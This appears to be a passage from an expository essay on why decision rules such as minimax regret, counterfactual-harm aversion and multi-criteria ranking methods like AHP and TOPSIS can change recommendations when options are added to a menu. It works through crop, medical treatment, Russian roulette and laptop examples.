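In 1954 Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret because it can pick one option from a menu of four, then a different one when an option it hadn't picked is removed. He considered this "very serious" and felt that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Manski points out that Chernoff gave no further argument. Manski thinks the important question is whether violating this principle makes anyone worse off, and when minimax regret picks a single option, no other option on the menu dominates it.

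That reply shows that the rule doesn't waste anything, but it doesn't settle the farmer's problem. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so she could avoid dominated crops and still plant either. The immunity results are a better answer to Chernoff, because they show that an option must be the best in some state to have any influence. C is a poor crop overall, but it isn't undesirable in a wet year. This answer is less reassuring for D, whose seller may have designed it to have that influence.

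Another way to assess the rule is to ask what one would have to give up to avoid it. The mathematician John Milnor did this in *Games Against Nature* (1951), which studies criteria for decisions under uncertainty by means of axioms. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give a version in which several rules share these requirements:

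- The rule ranks everything on a given menu, without cycles.
- The names and order of the options and states make no difference.
- An option that pays more in every state ranks higher.
- Tiny changes in payoffs don't cause jumps in the ranking.
- Listing the same state twice makes no difference.
- A half-and-half mixture of two tied options is at least as good as either.

Two further requirements divide the rules. One is that added options never change the ranking of the existing ones. The other is that risks the chooser can't avoid don't change the ranking either. Suppose the government pays every farmer 4 in a wet year, whatever she plants. This arguably shouldn't affect which crop she picks. But A now pays 6 in a dry year and 10 in a wet one, and B pays 10 and 7, so maximin switches from A to B. Minimax regret doesn't switch, because the payment raises the best crop's payoff by the same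 amount as every other crop's, which leaves the regrets unchanged.

Puppe and Schlag prove that maximin is the only rule that meets the shared requirements, ignores all added options, and ignores unavoidable risks that are the same in every state. Minimax regret is the only rule that meets the shared requirements, ignores added options that are never the single best, and ignores unavoidable risks even when they vary with the state. Both results assume that the range of possible payoffs overlaps between states. So no rule can meet the shared requirements and ignore all added options and all unavoidable risks, because it would have to be both maximin and minimax regret, which differ on A and B.

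Maximising expected payoff ignores both C and the government's payment, but it needs weights for the states. If the weights are equal, the recommendation can depend on how the states are divided. With one dry state and one wet state, B averages 6.5 and A averages 6. If someone splits "wet" into "wet spring" and "wet autumn", with the same payoffs in both, B's average falls to about 5.3 and the rule recommends A. An adviser without probabilities therefore has to let something seemingly irrelevant affect its advice, whether that is an unchosen crop, a payment everyone gets, or how the states are divided.

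Minimax regret still has the last problem in practice. Its answer depends heavily on which extreme states are on the list, though not on how many times each state appears. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner sets n continuous quantities and the costs are well behaved, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer, however many the planner drew up. Someone who refused to pick arbitrary probabilities may therefore get a result that depends on an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios.

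### What a reversal reveals about beliefs

Often the farmer can give only a range of probabilities. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses failures of independence to identify ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that the chooser doesn't reduce to a single probability. In models of this kind, the chooser works out each option's expected regret under every probability in the range, then picks the option whose largest expected regret is smallest.

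Suppose the farmer thinks the chance of a wet year is between 40% and 70%. Without C, the largest expected regret is 2.4 for A and 2.1 for B, so she picks B. With C, it is 5.4 for A, 6.3 for B and 6 for C, so she switches to A. If her range is instead 40% to 50%, the largest expected regret is 2.4 for A and 1.5 for B without C, and 5 for A and 4.5 for B with C, so she picks B both times.

B has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of a wet year is below 4/7, or about 57%. If her entire range of probabilities lies on one side of that figure, the same crop is better throughout it, and adding another crop cannot reverse her choice. An observer who sees her switch between A and B, and knows that she follows the rule, can infer that her range includes 4/7. Buturak and Evren note that in models of minimax regret, inconsistencies of this kind disappear when the chooser has a single probability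 distribution.

This gives a way to check an adviser's justification. If an AI system tells the farmer that there is a 50% chance of a wet year and then switches from B to A because of C, it can't justify the switch by minimax regret under ambiguity, because it has claimed to know the probability. More recent theory hasn't removed the dependence. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on Stoye's work to make a chooser's plans consistent over time, but its axioms still prevent added options from changing a choice only when those options are never strictly the best.

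### Regret theory

In 1982 the economists David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, published theories of regret as a feeling that people anticipate. Their chooser has probabilities, unlike Savage's, and compares what she would get with what she would have got from the alternative. She feels regret if the alternative would have paid more, and rejoices if it would have paid less. In the version of Bell's formula that Koch and colleagues give, the value of getting y when the other option would have paid z is

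y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − z))

where λ is a positive number. Losing out by some amount always hurts more than winning by the same amount pleases.

The theory can explain the Allais paradox, in which most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, which shouldn't change the choice under expected utility. Koch and colleagues find that Bell's formula reproduces both choices when λ is at least 0.003 and the gambles are independent.

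The drawback is that choices can form a cycle. This happens with X, Y and Z from above when the three states are equally likely and λ is 1. When the chooser compares Y with X, Y's lead of 3 in one state counts for about 23 points in its favour, while X's leads of 1 and 2 in the other states count for about 3.4 and 9.3 points against it. The chooser therefore picks Y, although both options have the same average payoff. Z beats Y and X beats Z by the same calculation. The cycle arises because one large shortfall counts for more than several small ones with the same total. By the earlier argument about cycles, such a chooser must also violate contraction consistency when all three options are on the menu.

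Could a milder form of regret avoid this? Sushil Bikhchandani and Uzi Segal answered the question in 2011. As Koch and colleagues restate the result, choices between pairs are free of circles for all lotteries, however their payoffs are correlated, exactly when the value of getting y instead of z has the form

u(y) + h(y, z), where h(y, z) = h(z, y)

The second term can represent feelings of any strength about the two payoffs together, but it is the same whichever option the chooser takes, so it cancels when she compares them and leaves ordinary expected utility. Regret that always yields transitive choices therefore never changes a choice between two options. A regret theorist can still say that someone's choices happen to be transitive over the gambles she faces, but can't guarantee this for every set of gambles.

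### Does a missed opportunity matter?

The natural defence of a regret-based reversal is that missed opportunities are part of the outcome. For the farmer, getting 3 from crop B when the best alternative would have given 6 is different from getting 3 when it would have given 12. This defence redescribes the option, as the defence of the dinner guest's choice did, and it raises the same question of whether the chooser has reason to care about the difference.

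She may well dislike missing out. In a wet year she will see her neighbours' fields of C, and she may know that she would find this hard to bear. If so, the adviser should take it into account, as it would anything else that would make her worse off. But this dislike isn't enough to produce the reversal. If each point of regret bothers her equally and she has probabilities, then by the averaging result C can't change her choice between A and B. She has to mind large misses disproportionately, or be unable to settle on a probability. An adviser can ask her about both, and the defence fails if it has simply assumed that she feels this way.

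Manski defends the rule without relying on feelings. For him, the largest regret measures how much worse the chooser could do, through not knowing the true state, than the best she could have done. On that reading, the rule guarantees a limit on how far her choice can fall short of the best available crop. With only A and B on the menu, B is never more than 3 short. When C is added, B may be 9 short, while A is never more than 6 short. A farmer could reasonably want the smallest maximum shortfall. But these figures, though true, don't imply that A is a better crop than B, and adding C hasn't reduced B's payoff in any weather.

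Both defences require that C was a real opportunity. If the farmer could always have bought C's seed from another merchant, she was already forgoing it when the adviser recommended B, so the first recommendation should have taken C into account. If C is out of stock everywhere, she loses nothing by not planting it. The listed options are therefore a poor guide to her real opportunities. A sequence of decisions makes this harder, since someone has to decide whether an option she gave up last month still counts as an opportunity.

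One can instead measure regret against a fixed reference set. If that set contains A, B and C, the benchmark is always 10 in a dry year and 12 in a wet one. The largest shortfalls are then 6 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C, whatever the shop has in stock, so the rule picks A from both menus. Each option's largest shortfall is fixed, so the rule satisfies contraction consistency. Koch and colleagues prove this more generally for rules that evaluate options against a fixed context. The seller's trick also stops working, because crop D falls 15 short of the benchmark in a dry year and adding it to the menu doesn't change the figures for the other crops.

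But someone has to choose the reference set, and the choice can decide the recommendation. With only A and B in the set, the rule would favour B from every menu that contains both and nothing it ranks higher. Koch and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the preference between two lotteries flips when a third lottery in the background is changed, even though the third is never on the menu. A merchant who wanted to sell A could put C in the set permanently. The fixed set is an improvement mainly because people can inspect it. An operator can write it down in advance, give a reason for including each option, and record the date of any revision prompted by a new crop that farmers can actually buy.

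### Asking a question instead

AI researchers have long used the rule for preference elicitation, where a system asks a user questions to find out what she wants. In 2003 Tianhan Wang and Craig Boutilier proposed using minimax regret for this. The unknown states are the user's possible tastes instead of the weather. The system keeps track of every utility function that fits her answers so far, and recommends the option whose largest regret over those functions is smallest. If that regret is still too large, it asks another question.

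The crop numbers can also serve as scores for three laptops. The dry-year column rates each laptop for a customer who cares only about speed, and the wet-year column rates it for one who cares only about battery life. Before asking the customer anything, the system recommends B from A and B, and A from all three, just as it did for the farmer. If she then says that only speed matters, it recommends B from both menus. If she says that only battery life matters, it recommends A from A and B, and C from all three, which is consistent because the laptop it switches to is the one that was added.

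A partial answer can be enough to prevent the reversal. Suppose she says that battery life matters no more to her than speed, and the system scores each laptop by a weighted average of the two columns. Battery life then has a weight of at most 50%, and B scores higher than A at every weight below 57%, so C can no longer cause a switch between them. If she had said only that battery life's weight is between 40% and 70%, the reversal would remain, and the system would have a good reason to ask whether the weight is above or below 57%.

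## Rules that avoid harm

A regret rule compares each option with the best one available. A doctor who follows the maxim "first, do no harm" instead asks whether the patient would have been better off without the treatment. If the patient recovers, she doesn't consider the treatment harmful just because another drug would have worked faster.

Philosophers call the most widely accepted version of this idea the counterfactual comparative account. It holds that an action harms someone if she would have been better off had nobody performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. They choose a default action, such as giving no treatment, and ask how much worse off each person ends up than she would have been under the default. Anyone who does equally well or better counts as zero. Averaging over everyone gives

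expected harm of x = average of max(0, utility under the default − utility under x)

Suppose half of all patients with some disease die if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20%, who are allergic to it. The survival rates are equal, but half of the allergic patients, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without treatment. Treatment 2 kills them, while treatment 1 kills nobody. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

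### Measuring harm from a fixed default

An adviser that only minimised harm could always recommend the default, since nothing is worse than itself. Richens and colleagues instead subtract harm from utility:

harm-penalised utility of x = expected utility of x − λ × expected harm of x

The number λ measures the adviser's harm aversion. When λ is 0, the adviser maximises ordinary expected utility. An option's expected utility equals the default's plus the option's expected benefit minus its expected harm, so the adviser in effect counts one unit of harm as heavily as 1 + λ units of benefit. When λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

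Their main example is an AI assistant that manages an investment. Alice has put $80 into the stock market and expects a normally distributed return with a mean and standard deviation of $100 each. The assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

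An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies Alice's investment by 20, so she loses $2,000 where she would have lost $100. The usual remedy is to subtract a multiple of the variance. But at any penalty, an assistant that does this never makes the clever trade. It rescales the investment if the penalty is low and cancels it if the penalty is high. The clever trade leaves Alice better off whatever the market does, but the variance formula counts the market's swings as if the assistant had caused them.

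The harm-averse assistant compares each action with leaving the investment alone. Figures are in dollars.

| Action | Expected return | Expected harm | Score, λ = 5 | Score, λ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 20 | 2,000 | 158 | 1,208 | −375 |
| Clever trade | 110 | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| Leave alone | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Cancel | 80 | 51 | −173 | −680 |

The assistant multiplies by 20 until λ reaches about 11.9, and makes the trade above that.

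Each action's score depends only on that action and the default, so removing "cancel" or adding a fifth action doesn't change the other scores. Harm-penalised utility with a fixed default is therefore a fixed scale and satisfies contraction consistency, even when the default is not on the menu. If Alice's broker is closing her account and she can't leave the investment alone, the assistant can still measure harm against what she would have had if she'd left it alone.

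Richens and colleagues also tried the rule on a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials, with a dose of zero as the default. Compared with the most effective dose, a lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and reduced the improvement in symptoms by only 2%.

### Who chooses the default

Richens and colleagues let whoever is asking about harm choose the default, much as researchers choose the control group for a trial. If Alice doesn't give Bob her golf clubs, she hasn't harmed him, because the natural default is that she keeps them. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the natural default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. Similarly, a doctor who fails to give a standard treatment harms the patient, but a passer-by who does nothing only fails to help.

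The choice of default can decide the recommendation. If the default is no treatment, the rule prefers treatment 1 to treatment 2 at any positive λ. But if a hospital already gives everyone treatment 2 and uses that as its default, treatment 2 causes no harm by definition. Treatment 1 then harms the patients who die under it but would have survived treatment 2, who make up 16% of patients in the model that Richens and colleagues use. Because the two treatments have equal survival rates, the rule now prefers treatment 2.

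An adviser that takes its default from the list can become menu-dependent in this way. Suppose its default is always the cheapest listed option, and treatment 2 is cheaper than treatment 1. If the list contains only these two treatments, treatment 2 is the default and the adviser recommends it. Adding "no treatment", which costs nothing, makes that the default, and the adviser then recommends treatment 1.

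An adviser might do without a default and compare each option with whatever would have been best for the patient. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern have proposed a definition of harm along these lines. Richens and colleagues object that it makes treatment 1 harmful merely because treatment 2 exists. By this definition, treatment 1 harms nobody if the only alternative is no treatment, but it harms 16% of patients once treatment 2 is available. A rule that forbids any option with more than a 10% chance of harm would therefore allow treatment 1 when treatment 2 is unavailable, but forbid every option when treatment 2 is available.

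A patient's shortfall from the best available outcome is her regret, as defined in the previous section, and minimising average regret is the same as maximising expected utility. So if the adviser ranks the options by this kind of average harm, adding treatment 2 can make treatment 1 "harmful" without changing its rank relative to no treatment.

### Harm against each rival on the list

Comparing the options pair by pair causes more trouble. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows this with three hypothetical treatments for latent tuberculosis and six outcomes ranked from worst to best.

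| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1: death within a year (1/6) | 4: still latent (5/6) |
| Strong antibiotics | 2: extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (1/2) | 5: cured, with side effects (1/2) |
| Weak antibiotics | 3: multiple drug-resistant tuberculosis (5/6) | 6: cured, no side effects (1/6) |

One rule is to switch to a new treatment if it is at least as likely to help a patient as to harm her. A trial shows how common each outcome is under each treatment, but not how the same patient would have done under both, so the probability of harm can only be narrowed to a range.

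- Strong antibiotics instead of no treatment harm a patient only if she gets 2 and would have had 4. The probability is between 1/3 and 1/2, so the rule switches to strong antibiotics.
- Weak antibiotics instead of strong ones harm a patient only if she gets 3 and would have had 5. The range is again 1/3 to 1/2, so the rule switches to weak antibiotics.
- Weak antibiotics instead of no treatment harm a patient if she gets 3 and would have had 4. The probability is between 2/3 and 5/6, so the rule goes back to no treatment.

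A clinic that changed its standard treatment after each of the first two trials would end up harming at least two thirds of its patients, compared with having done nothing. Sawant and Stensrud built the example to produce a cycle, but it doesn't require an unusual pattern of outcomes. The first two comparisons become ties only if outcomes under the different treatments are perfectly negatively correlated.

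The earlier argument about cycles showed that an adviser with such pairwise preferences must become menu-dependent when it has to pick one of the three treatments. Suppose, for example, that it adds up each treatment's probabilities of harm relative to every other treatment on the list and recommends the one with the lowest total. Suppose also that a patient's outcomes under the three treatments are independent.

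| Treatment | Harm against no treatment | Harm against strong | Harm against weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | – | 21/36 | 11/36 | 32/36 |
| Strong antibiotics | 15/36 | – | 21/36 | 36/36 |
| Weak antibiotics | 25/36 | 15/36 | – | 40/36 |

When the list contains only no treatment and strong antibiotics, the totals are 21/36 for no treatment and 15/36 for strong antibiotics, and the adviser recommends strong antibiotics. When weak antibiotics are added to the list, the adviser recommends no treatment instead.

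The adviser could truthfully say that patients on strong antibiotics would often have done better on weak ones. But it isn't recommending weak antibiotics, which have the highest total of the three. A patient deciding between strong antibiotics and no antibiotics learns nothing new about either option from this explanation.

The totals are also easy to manipulate. Suppose the maker of the strong antibiotics lists them again under a second brand name, and both brands have the same effect on every patient. Neither brand harms anyone relative to the other, but each rival option is now compared with both. The totals become 53/36 for no treatment, 36/36 for each strong brand and 55/36 for weak antibiotics, so the adviser goes back to recommending strong antibiotics.

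Sawant and Stensrud blame the cycle on counting every harm equally. Saving one sixth of patients from death with strong antibiotics counts the same as sparing one sixth the side effects of a cure. An adviser can fix this by measuring how much worse off a patient is with one treatment than with the other. The difference between two treatments' expected harms then equals the difference between their expected utilities, so pairwise comparisons cannot form a cycle. If the adviser uses the ranks 1 to 6 as utilities, for example, all three treatments average 3.5 and every pair is a tie.

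Adding up harms over several rival options still makes recommendations depend on the menu. When no treatment and strong antibiotics are the only options, they tie at 30/36 each. Adding weak antibiotics breaks the tie, with totals of 55/36 for no treatment and 60/36 for strong antibiotics. If being cured with side effects is worth 5.1 instead of 5, and being cured without them 5.9 instead of 6, the adviser prefers strong antibiotics when there are two options but no treatment when there are three.

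### The Russian roulette objection

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, attack harm aversion with a case that has only two options and two outcomes. Someone has to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun, which holds one bullet. She may switch to a seven-chamber gun, which also holds one. Obviously she should switch. But suppose her adviser gives a death caused by switching twice the weight of a life saved by it. If the results of the two guns are independent, then in 42 equally likely cases she survives with either gun in 30 and dies with either in 1. Switching saves her in 6 cases and kills her in 5. The value of switching is

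0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21

so the adviser tells her to keep the six-chamber gun. Out of 42 people who follow this advice, 7 will die on average, compared with 6 if they all switch.

These weights are equivalent to harm-penalised utility with λ = 1 and the six-chamber gun as the default. In this case any λ above 0.2 gives the same bad advice. The rule also favours whichever gun she starts with. If she already held the seven-chamber gun, switching to the six-chamber gun would be worth 0.5 × 5/42 − 6/42 = −1/12, so she would not switch.

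The result depends on independence, which *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) also assumes for this example. If everyone who would die with the seven-chamber gun would also die with the six-chamber one, switching would harm nobody.

Gelman and Mikhaeil trace the problem to treating the result of a spin as a trait of the person. They would calculate her chance of survival with each gun before applying the unequal weights. Switching raises that chance from 5/6 to 6/7, so it has a value of 0.5 × 1/42 = 1/84, which is positive.

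Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast this with two antidotes to a snakebite. One fails in the one-sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and the other fails in the one-seventh who have a different, unrelated condition. The numbers are the same as for the guns, but changing the antidote would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved, even if no doctor can tell who they are. Gelman and Mikhaeil think one might reasonably give extra weight to the people harmed by such a change.

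Koch and colleagues reply with a case from criminal justice that has the same numbers. A judge can release an arrestee or set cash bail. Five sixths of arrestees avoid rearrest if released, and six sevenths do if they have to post bail. If each arrestee's outcomes under release and bail are independent, then out of every 42 arrestees, bail prevents the rearrest of six and leads to the rearrest of five who would otherwise have avoided it. A judge who worries about state coercion could reasonably give more weight to the five rearrests that bail leads to, and release everyone.

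This shows that the weights aren't absurd everywhere, but it supports counting counterfactual harm less than it seems to, because a judge could reach the same decision with an ordinary utility function that subtracts a fixed amount for imposing bail. Koch and colleagues themselves point out that a large enough penalty for switching would also make an ordinary utility function favor the six-chamber gun.

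They also criticise the proposed repair. The unequal weights are defined for life and death, and they can be extended to probabilities of survival in more than one way. One extension favours the seven-chamber gun. Another agrees with it whenever the outcomes are certain, but gives −1/21 again here. With two options, Gelman and Mikhaeil's version always recommends the one with the better chance of survival, so the extra weight on harm no longer affects the decision. Gelman and Mikhaeil would accept this for the guns. They want to keep the extra weight for lasting differences between patients, such as whether a headache is a migraine that the treatment can't help.

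### Ranking everything that could have happened

Koch and colleagues have a more general reply to the charge of incoherence. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that someone who ranks lotteries maximises the expected value of some utility function exactly when her ranking meets four conditions:

- She can compare any two lotteries.
- Her preferences contain no cycles.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't reverse her preference between them.
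- Small enough changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference.

Harm-averse preferences can break these conditions if the prizes are just "live" and "die". Koch and colleagues use more detailed prizes, such as "chose the seven-chamber gun, died, and would have lived with the other". A counterfactual utility function assigns a number to every such description, and the old theorem then applies unchanged. Preferences over these full sets of potential outcomes are coherent exactly when they maximise expected counterfactual utility.

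The tuberculosis cycle disappears too. "Strong antibiotics, when the alternative was no treatment" is now a different option from "strong antibiotics, when the alternative was weak ones", so no option appears in two comparisons under the same description.

Maurice made the same move when he split staying at home into two options, and it has the same limit here. It shows that a harm-averse adviser can be coherent, but it doesn't give the patient a reason to care about the alternative she didn't take. Koch and colleagues don't claim that it does. They think choosing the utility function is up to the decision-maker, and a statistician's job is to work out what follows from it.

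Patients and clinics still need a recommendation from an ordinary list of treatments. Koch and colleagues describe two methods, which they call projections, for turning preferences over full sets of outcomes into choices from such a list.

The menu-dependent projection uses only what would have happened under the options on the current menu. Regret theory does the same, as does the adviser that added up harms in the tuberculosis example. Choices made this way can form cycles and violate contraction consistency.

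The context-dependent projection uses what would have happened under every option in a fixed reference set, like the one for regret in the previous section, so its choices satisfy contraction consistency. If the reference set contains all three tuberculosis treatments, the totals are always 32/36, 36/36 and 40/36. The adviser recommends leaving the patient untreated rather than giving strong antibiotics, even in a clinic that has never stocked weak ones.

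One drawback, as with regret, is that the ranking of two options can depend on something nobody can choose. In Koch and colleagues' case of the background lottery, lottery A pays 1 for certain and lottery B pays 1 half the time. Under their utility function, A is worth the probability that the background lottery, C, pays nothing, and B is worth its own chance of paying, 1/2. If C pays a quarter of the time, A is worth 3/4 and ranks above B. If C pays three quarters of the time, A is worth 1/4 and ranks below B. The effect looks arbitrary with a utility function this odd, but even with a more natural one, the adviser would still be telling a patient that a drug harms her relative to another drug she could never have had.

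The other drawback is that options with the same chances of payment can get different values. Suppose C pays a quarter of the time and is worth 5/8, so the adviser prefers A to C and C to B. Choosing A with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3 gives the same chances of payment as B. Someone who cared only about payments would therefore have to rank B between A and C, but the adviser ranks it last.

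### What trials cannot show

A randomised trial can measure what share of patients survive with each treatment, but not how many of those who died on one would have lived on the other, because no patient both takes a drug and goes without it. Richens and colleagues could say that treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10% only because they assumed they knew how each treatment works. In a trial, 50% of patients would survive without treatment and 80% with either drug. Based on those results alone, each drug could harm anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients.

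When the mechanism is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper end of the range. This guarantees that the adviser gives harm at least as much weight as intended, but it also gives both treatments the same score, which removes the distinction that motivated the definition.

A trial cannot even show whether the recommendation reverses in the tuberculosis example. The totals above assumed independent outcomes. Suppose instead that strong antibiotics would fail in everyone who would die untreated and in everyone whom weak antibiotics would cure, and that these two groups do not overlap. Each treatment would have the same trial results as before, but the totals would be 36/36 for no treatment, 30/36 for strong antibiotics and 42/36 for weak ones, so the adviser would recommend strong antibiotics from both lists. An adviser that reports a reversal is therefore relying on an assumption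 that nobody can check.

The problem gets worse when the adviser gives harm extra weight. If harm counts w times as much as benefit, the trial results don't show whether strong antibiotics are better than no treatment when w is between 1 and 2.

Some rules avoid the problem. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove that standard trials can determine a rule's expected loss if and only if the loss is additive, meaning a sum of terms that each depend on only one option's outcome. With two options, the choices of an additive rule always match those of some ordinary utility function, because penalizing one option for what the other would have achieved has the same effect as rewarding the other for achieving it. With three or more options, an additive rule can make choices that no ordinary utility function would produce.

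Such a rule can also be menu-dependent. In one of Koch and Imai's examples, a judge can release an arrestee, release her under supervision, or detain her until trial. The loss includes a penalty for each milder decision that would also have prevented a crime. Suppose a crime adds 10 to the loss, supervision adds 2, detention adds 3, and each penalty adds 1.

| Decision | Chance of no crime | Loss before penalties | Loss if supervision is unavailable | Loss if it is available |
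|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 60% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Supervise | 80% | 4 | – | 4.6 |
| Detain | 100% | 3 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

The judge detains the arrestee when supervision is not an option and releases her when it is. Here the change at least has a norm behind it, since a court ought to have a reason for detaining someone when a milder measure would have been enough. But at least 40% of arrestees would commit no crime whether released or supervised, and the rule counts them twice. If it counted each person once, detention would have a loss between 3.8 and 4, which is never higher than the loss from release. The exact loss depends on how many people would commit no crime under both milder decisions, which is again a joint outcome that no trial can observe.

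### The case for expected utility

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to define harm without counterfactuals. On their interventionist definition, a treatment is harmful if patients' average utility is lower with it than with the standard treatment. A trial can measure both averages. Each treatment has its own average, so ranking treatments by it creates no cycles, and adding another treatment can't reverse the order of two others.

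Critics of the counterfactual approach also object to its results. Sarvet and Stensrud warn in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) that when the outcome is death, a policy based on counterfactual harm will in general let more people die. Dawid and Senn call the approach "dangerously misguided" in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023). The extra deaths come about as in the roulette example, where the adviser accepts one more death in 42 to avoid deaths that its own recommendation would cause.

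Defenders of harm aversion can answer that expected utility does not distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2. Richens and colleagues prove that no fixed adjustment, such as a larger penalty for deaths after treatment 2, solves this in every setting. If there are at least two alternatives to the default and their possible utilities overlap, then for any objective based only on actions and outcomes, there is some change in how the actions work after which maximizing that objective will lead to needless harm. Harm is needless here if another action would have caused less of it without lowering expected utility.

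This matters much more to someone who already cares whether the doctor or the disease caused a death than to someone who doesn't. If an adviser maximises expected utility, the needless harm in the theorem can arise only between options with equal expected utility, so the adviser has no reason to prefer either.

Expected utility has its own problem, since its answer can depend on the scale used to value the outcomes. Sawant and Stensrud try two more scales for the tuberculosis outcomes, both with the same order from worst to best.

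| Utilities of outcomes 1 to 6 | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

The second scale puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and the third does the opposite. A suitable scale can produce any order of the three options. Counting how often one option does better than another appears to avoid choosing a scale only because it treats a death and a mild side effect as equally important. A patient can say how bad she would find drug-resistant tuberculosis compared with a year of nausea, and her answer doesn't depend on which treatments the clinic stocks.

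A doctor who settles on a scale can give harm extra weight without making her advice depend on the menu. On the second scale, with no treatment as the fixed default and independent outcomes, strong antibiotics have an expected harm of about 0.83 and weak ones about 0.69. The doctor recommends strong antibiotics if her λ is below 2.2 and no treatment if it is above, whether or not weak antibiotics are on the menu.

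## Rankings computed from relative scores or pairwise votes

Rules about regret and harm depend on the other options because someone may care about a missed opportunity or an avoidable injury. Many ranking formulas do so only because they use the menu to set the scale for each option's score.

Suppose a shopping assistant gives laptop A 8 for speed and 4 for battery life, and laptop B 5 for speed and 6 for battery life. The customer weights speed at 0.55 and battery life at 0.45. To make the criteria comparable, the assistant rescales each one so that the worst laptop on the menu gets 0 and the best gets 1. The shop then adds laptop C, with 0 for speed and 5 for battery life.

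| Menu | Score of A | B | C | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.55 | 0.45 | – | A |
| A, B, C | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.23 | B |

Adding C stretches the speed scale from 3 points to 8. A's 3-point speed lead over B used to cover the entire scale, so it was worth 0.55. It now covers three eighths of the scale and is worth 0.21. B's lead in battery life still covers the entire battery life scale, so it is worth 0.45, as before.

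B beats C on both criteria and A doesn't, so C is the kind of decoy that produces the attraction effect. Adding such a decoy can change the ranking under this formula but not under minimax regret.

TOPSIS, another common formula, combines the best scores on the menu into an imaginary ideal option and the worst scores into an imaginary worst one. It ranks the real options by how close they are to the ideal relative to the worst. With these numbers, the classical version ranks A first whether or not C is listed. But if the shop instead adds a laptop with 7 for speed and 0 for battery life, which A beats on both criteria, A's score rises from 0.58 to 0.70 and B's from 0.42 to 0.73. TOPSIS then ranks B first, while the first formula still ranks A first. Which inferior laptop can change the advice therefore depends on the programmer's choice of formula, and the customer is unlikely to have a view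 about that choice.

### The dispute over rank reversal

Specialists call this problem rank reversal, and according to *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023), nearly every method in the field has some form of it. Most of the argument has been about the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty set out in 1980. *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018) reviewed 130 papers on rank reversal, 99 of which dealt with AHP.

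In AHP, the user supplies ratios. In an example from Saaty's *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, product A is five times as good as B in quality, B's price is three times as attractive as A's, and quality and price matter equally. In the "distributive" version of AHP, the options' shares on each criterion add up to 1. Saaty then adds C, which has the same quality as A at twice the price.

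| Option | Quality | Price | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, without C | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| B, without C | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| A, with C | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| B, with C | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The ratios between A and B are the same as before. B wins because A now has to split the quality share with C.

C costs twice as much as A for the same quality, so adding C ought to make A look cheap, but Saaty's explanation is that it makes A look overpriced. Elsewhere in the paper, he defends his formula by citing buyers who find a $300 product too expensive next to a $150 one, but think better of it once the shop adds a similar product for $1,000. The more expensive addition helps the $300 product in that example, whereas adding C hurts A under his formula.

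*On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (Belton and Gear, 1983) gave the first published example of a reversal in AHP. It proposed dividing each option's score by the highest score on that criterion, so that the shares no longer have to add up to 1. A then beats B by 0.67 to 0.60 with or without C. Aires and Ferreira recount that Saaty and his colleague Luis Vargas replied that this version can reverse too. This can happen when the new option has the highest score yet on one criterion but doesn't win overall. With the laptops, A beats B by 0.85 to 0.79 under this version. Adding a laptop with 16 for speed and 0 for battery life halves the other laptops' speed scores, and B then wins with 0.62, against 0.58 for A and 0.55 for the new laptop. Belton and Gear answered that the user should adjust the weights whenever the scale changes.

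Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, called AHP's rankings arbitrary and blamed the assumption that users can set weights without considering the options. The laptop customer shows what goes wrong. Her weight of 0.55 for speed could mean at least two things:

- The step from 5 to 8 in speed matters slightly more to her than the step from 4 to 6 in battery life. Then A is right on both menus, and the assistant should have raised the weight of speed to about 0.77 when C stretched the scale.
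- The step from 0 to 8 in speed matters slightly more to her than the step from 4 to 6 in battery life. Then B is right on both menus, and the first recommendation was a mistake.

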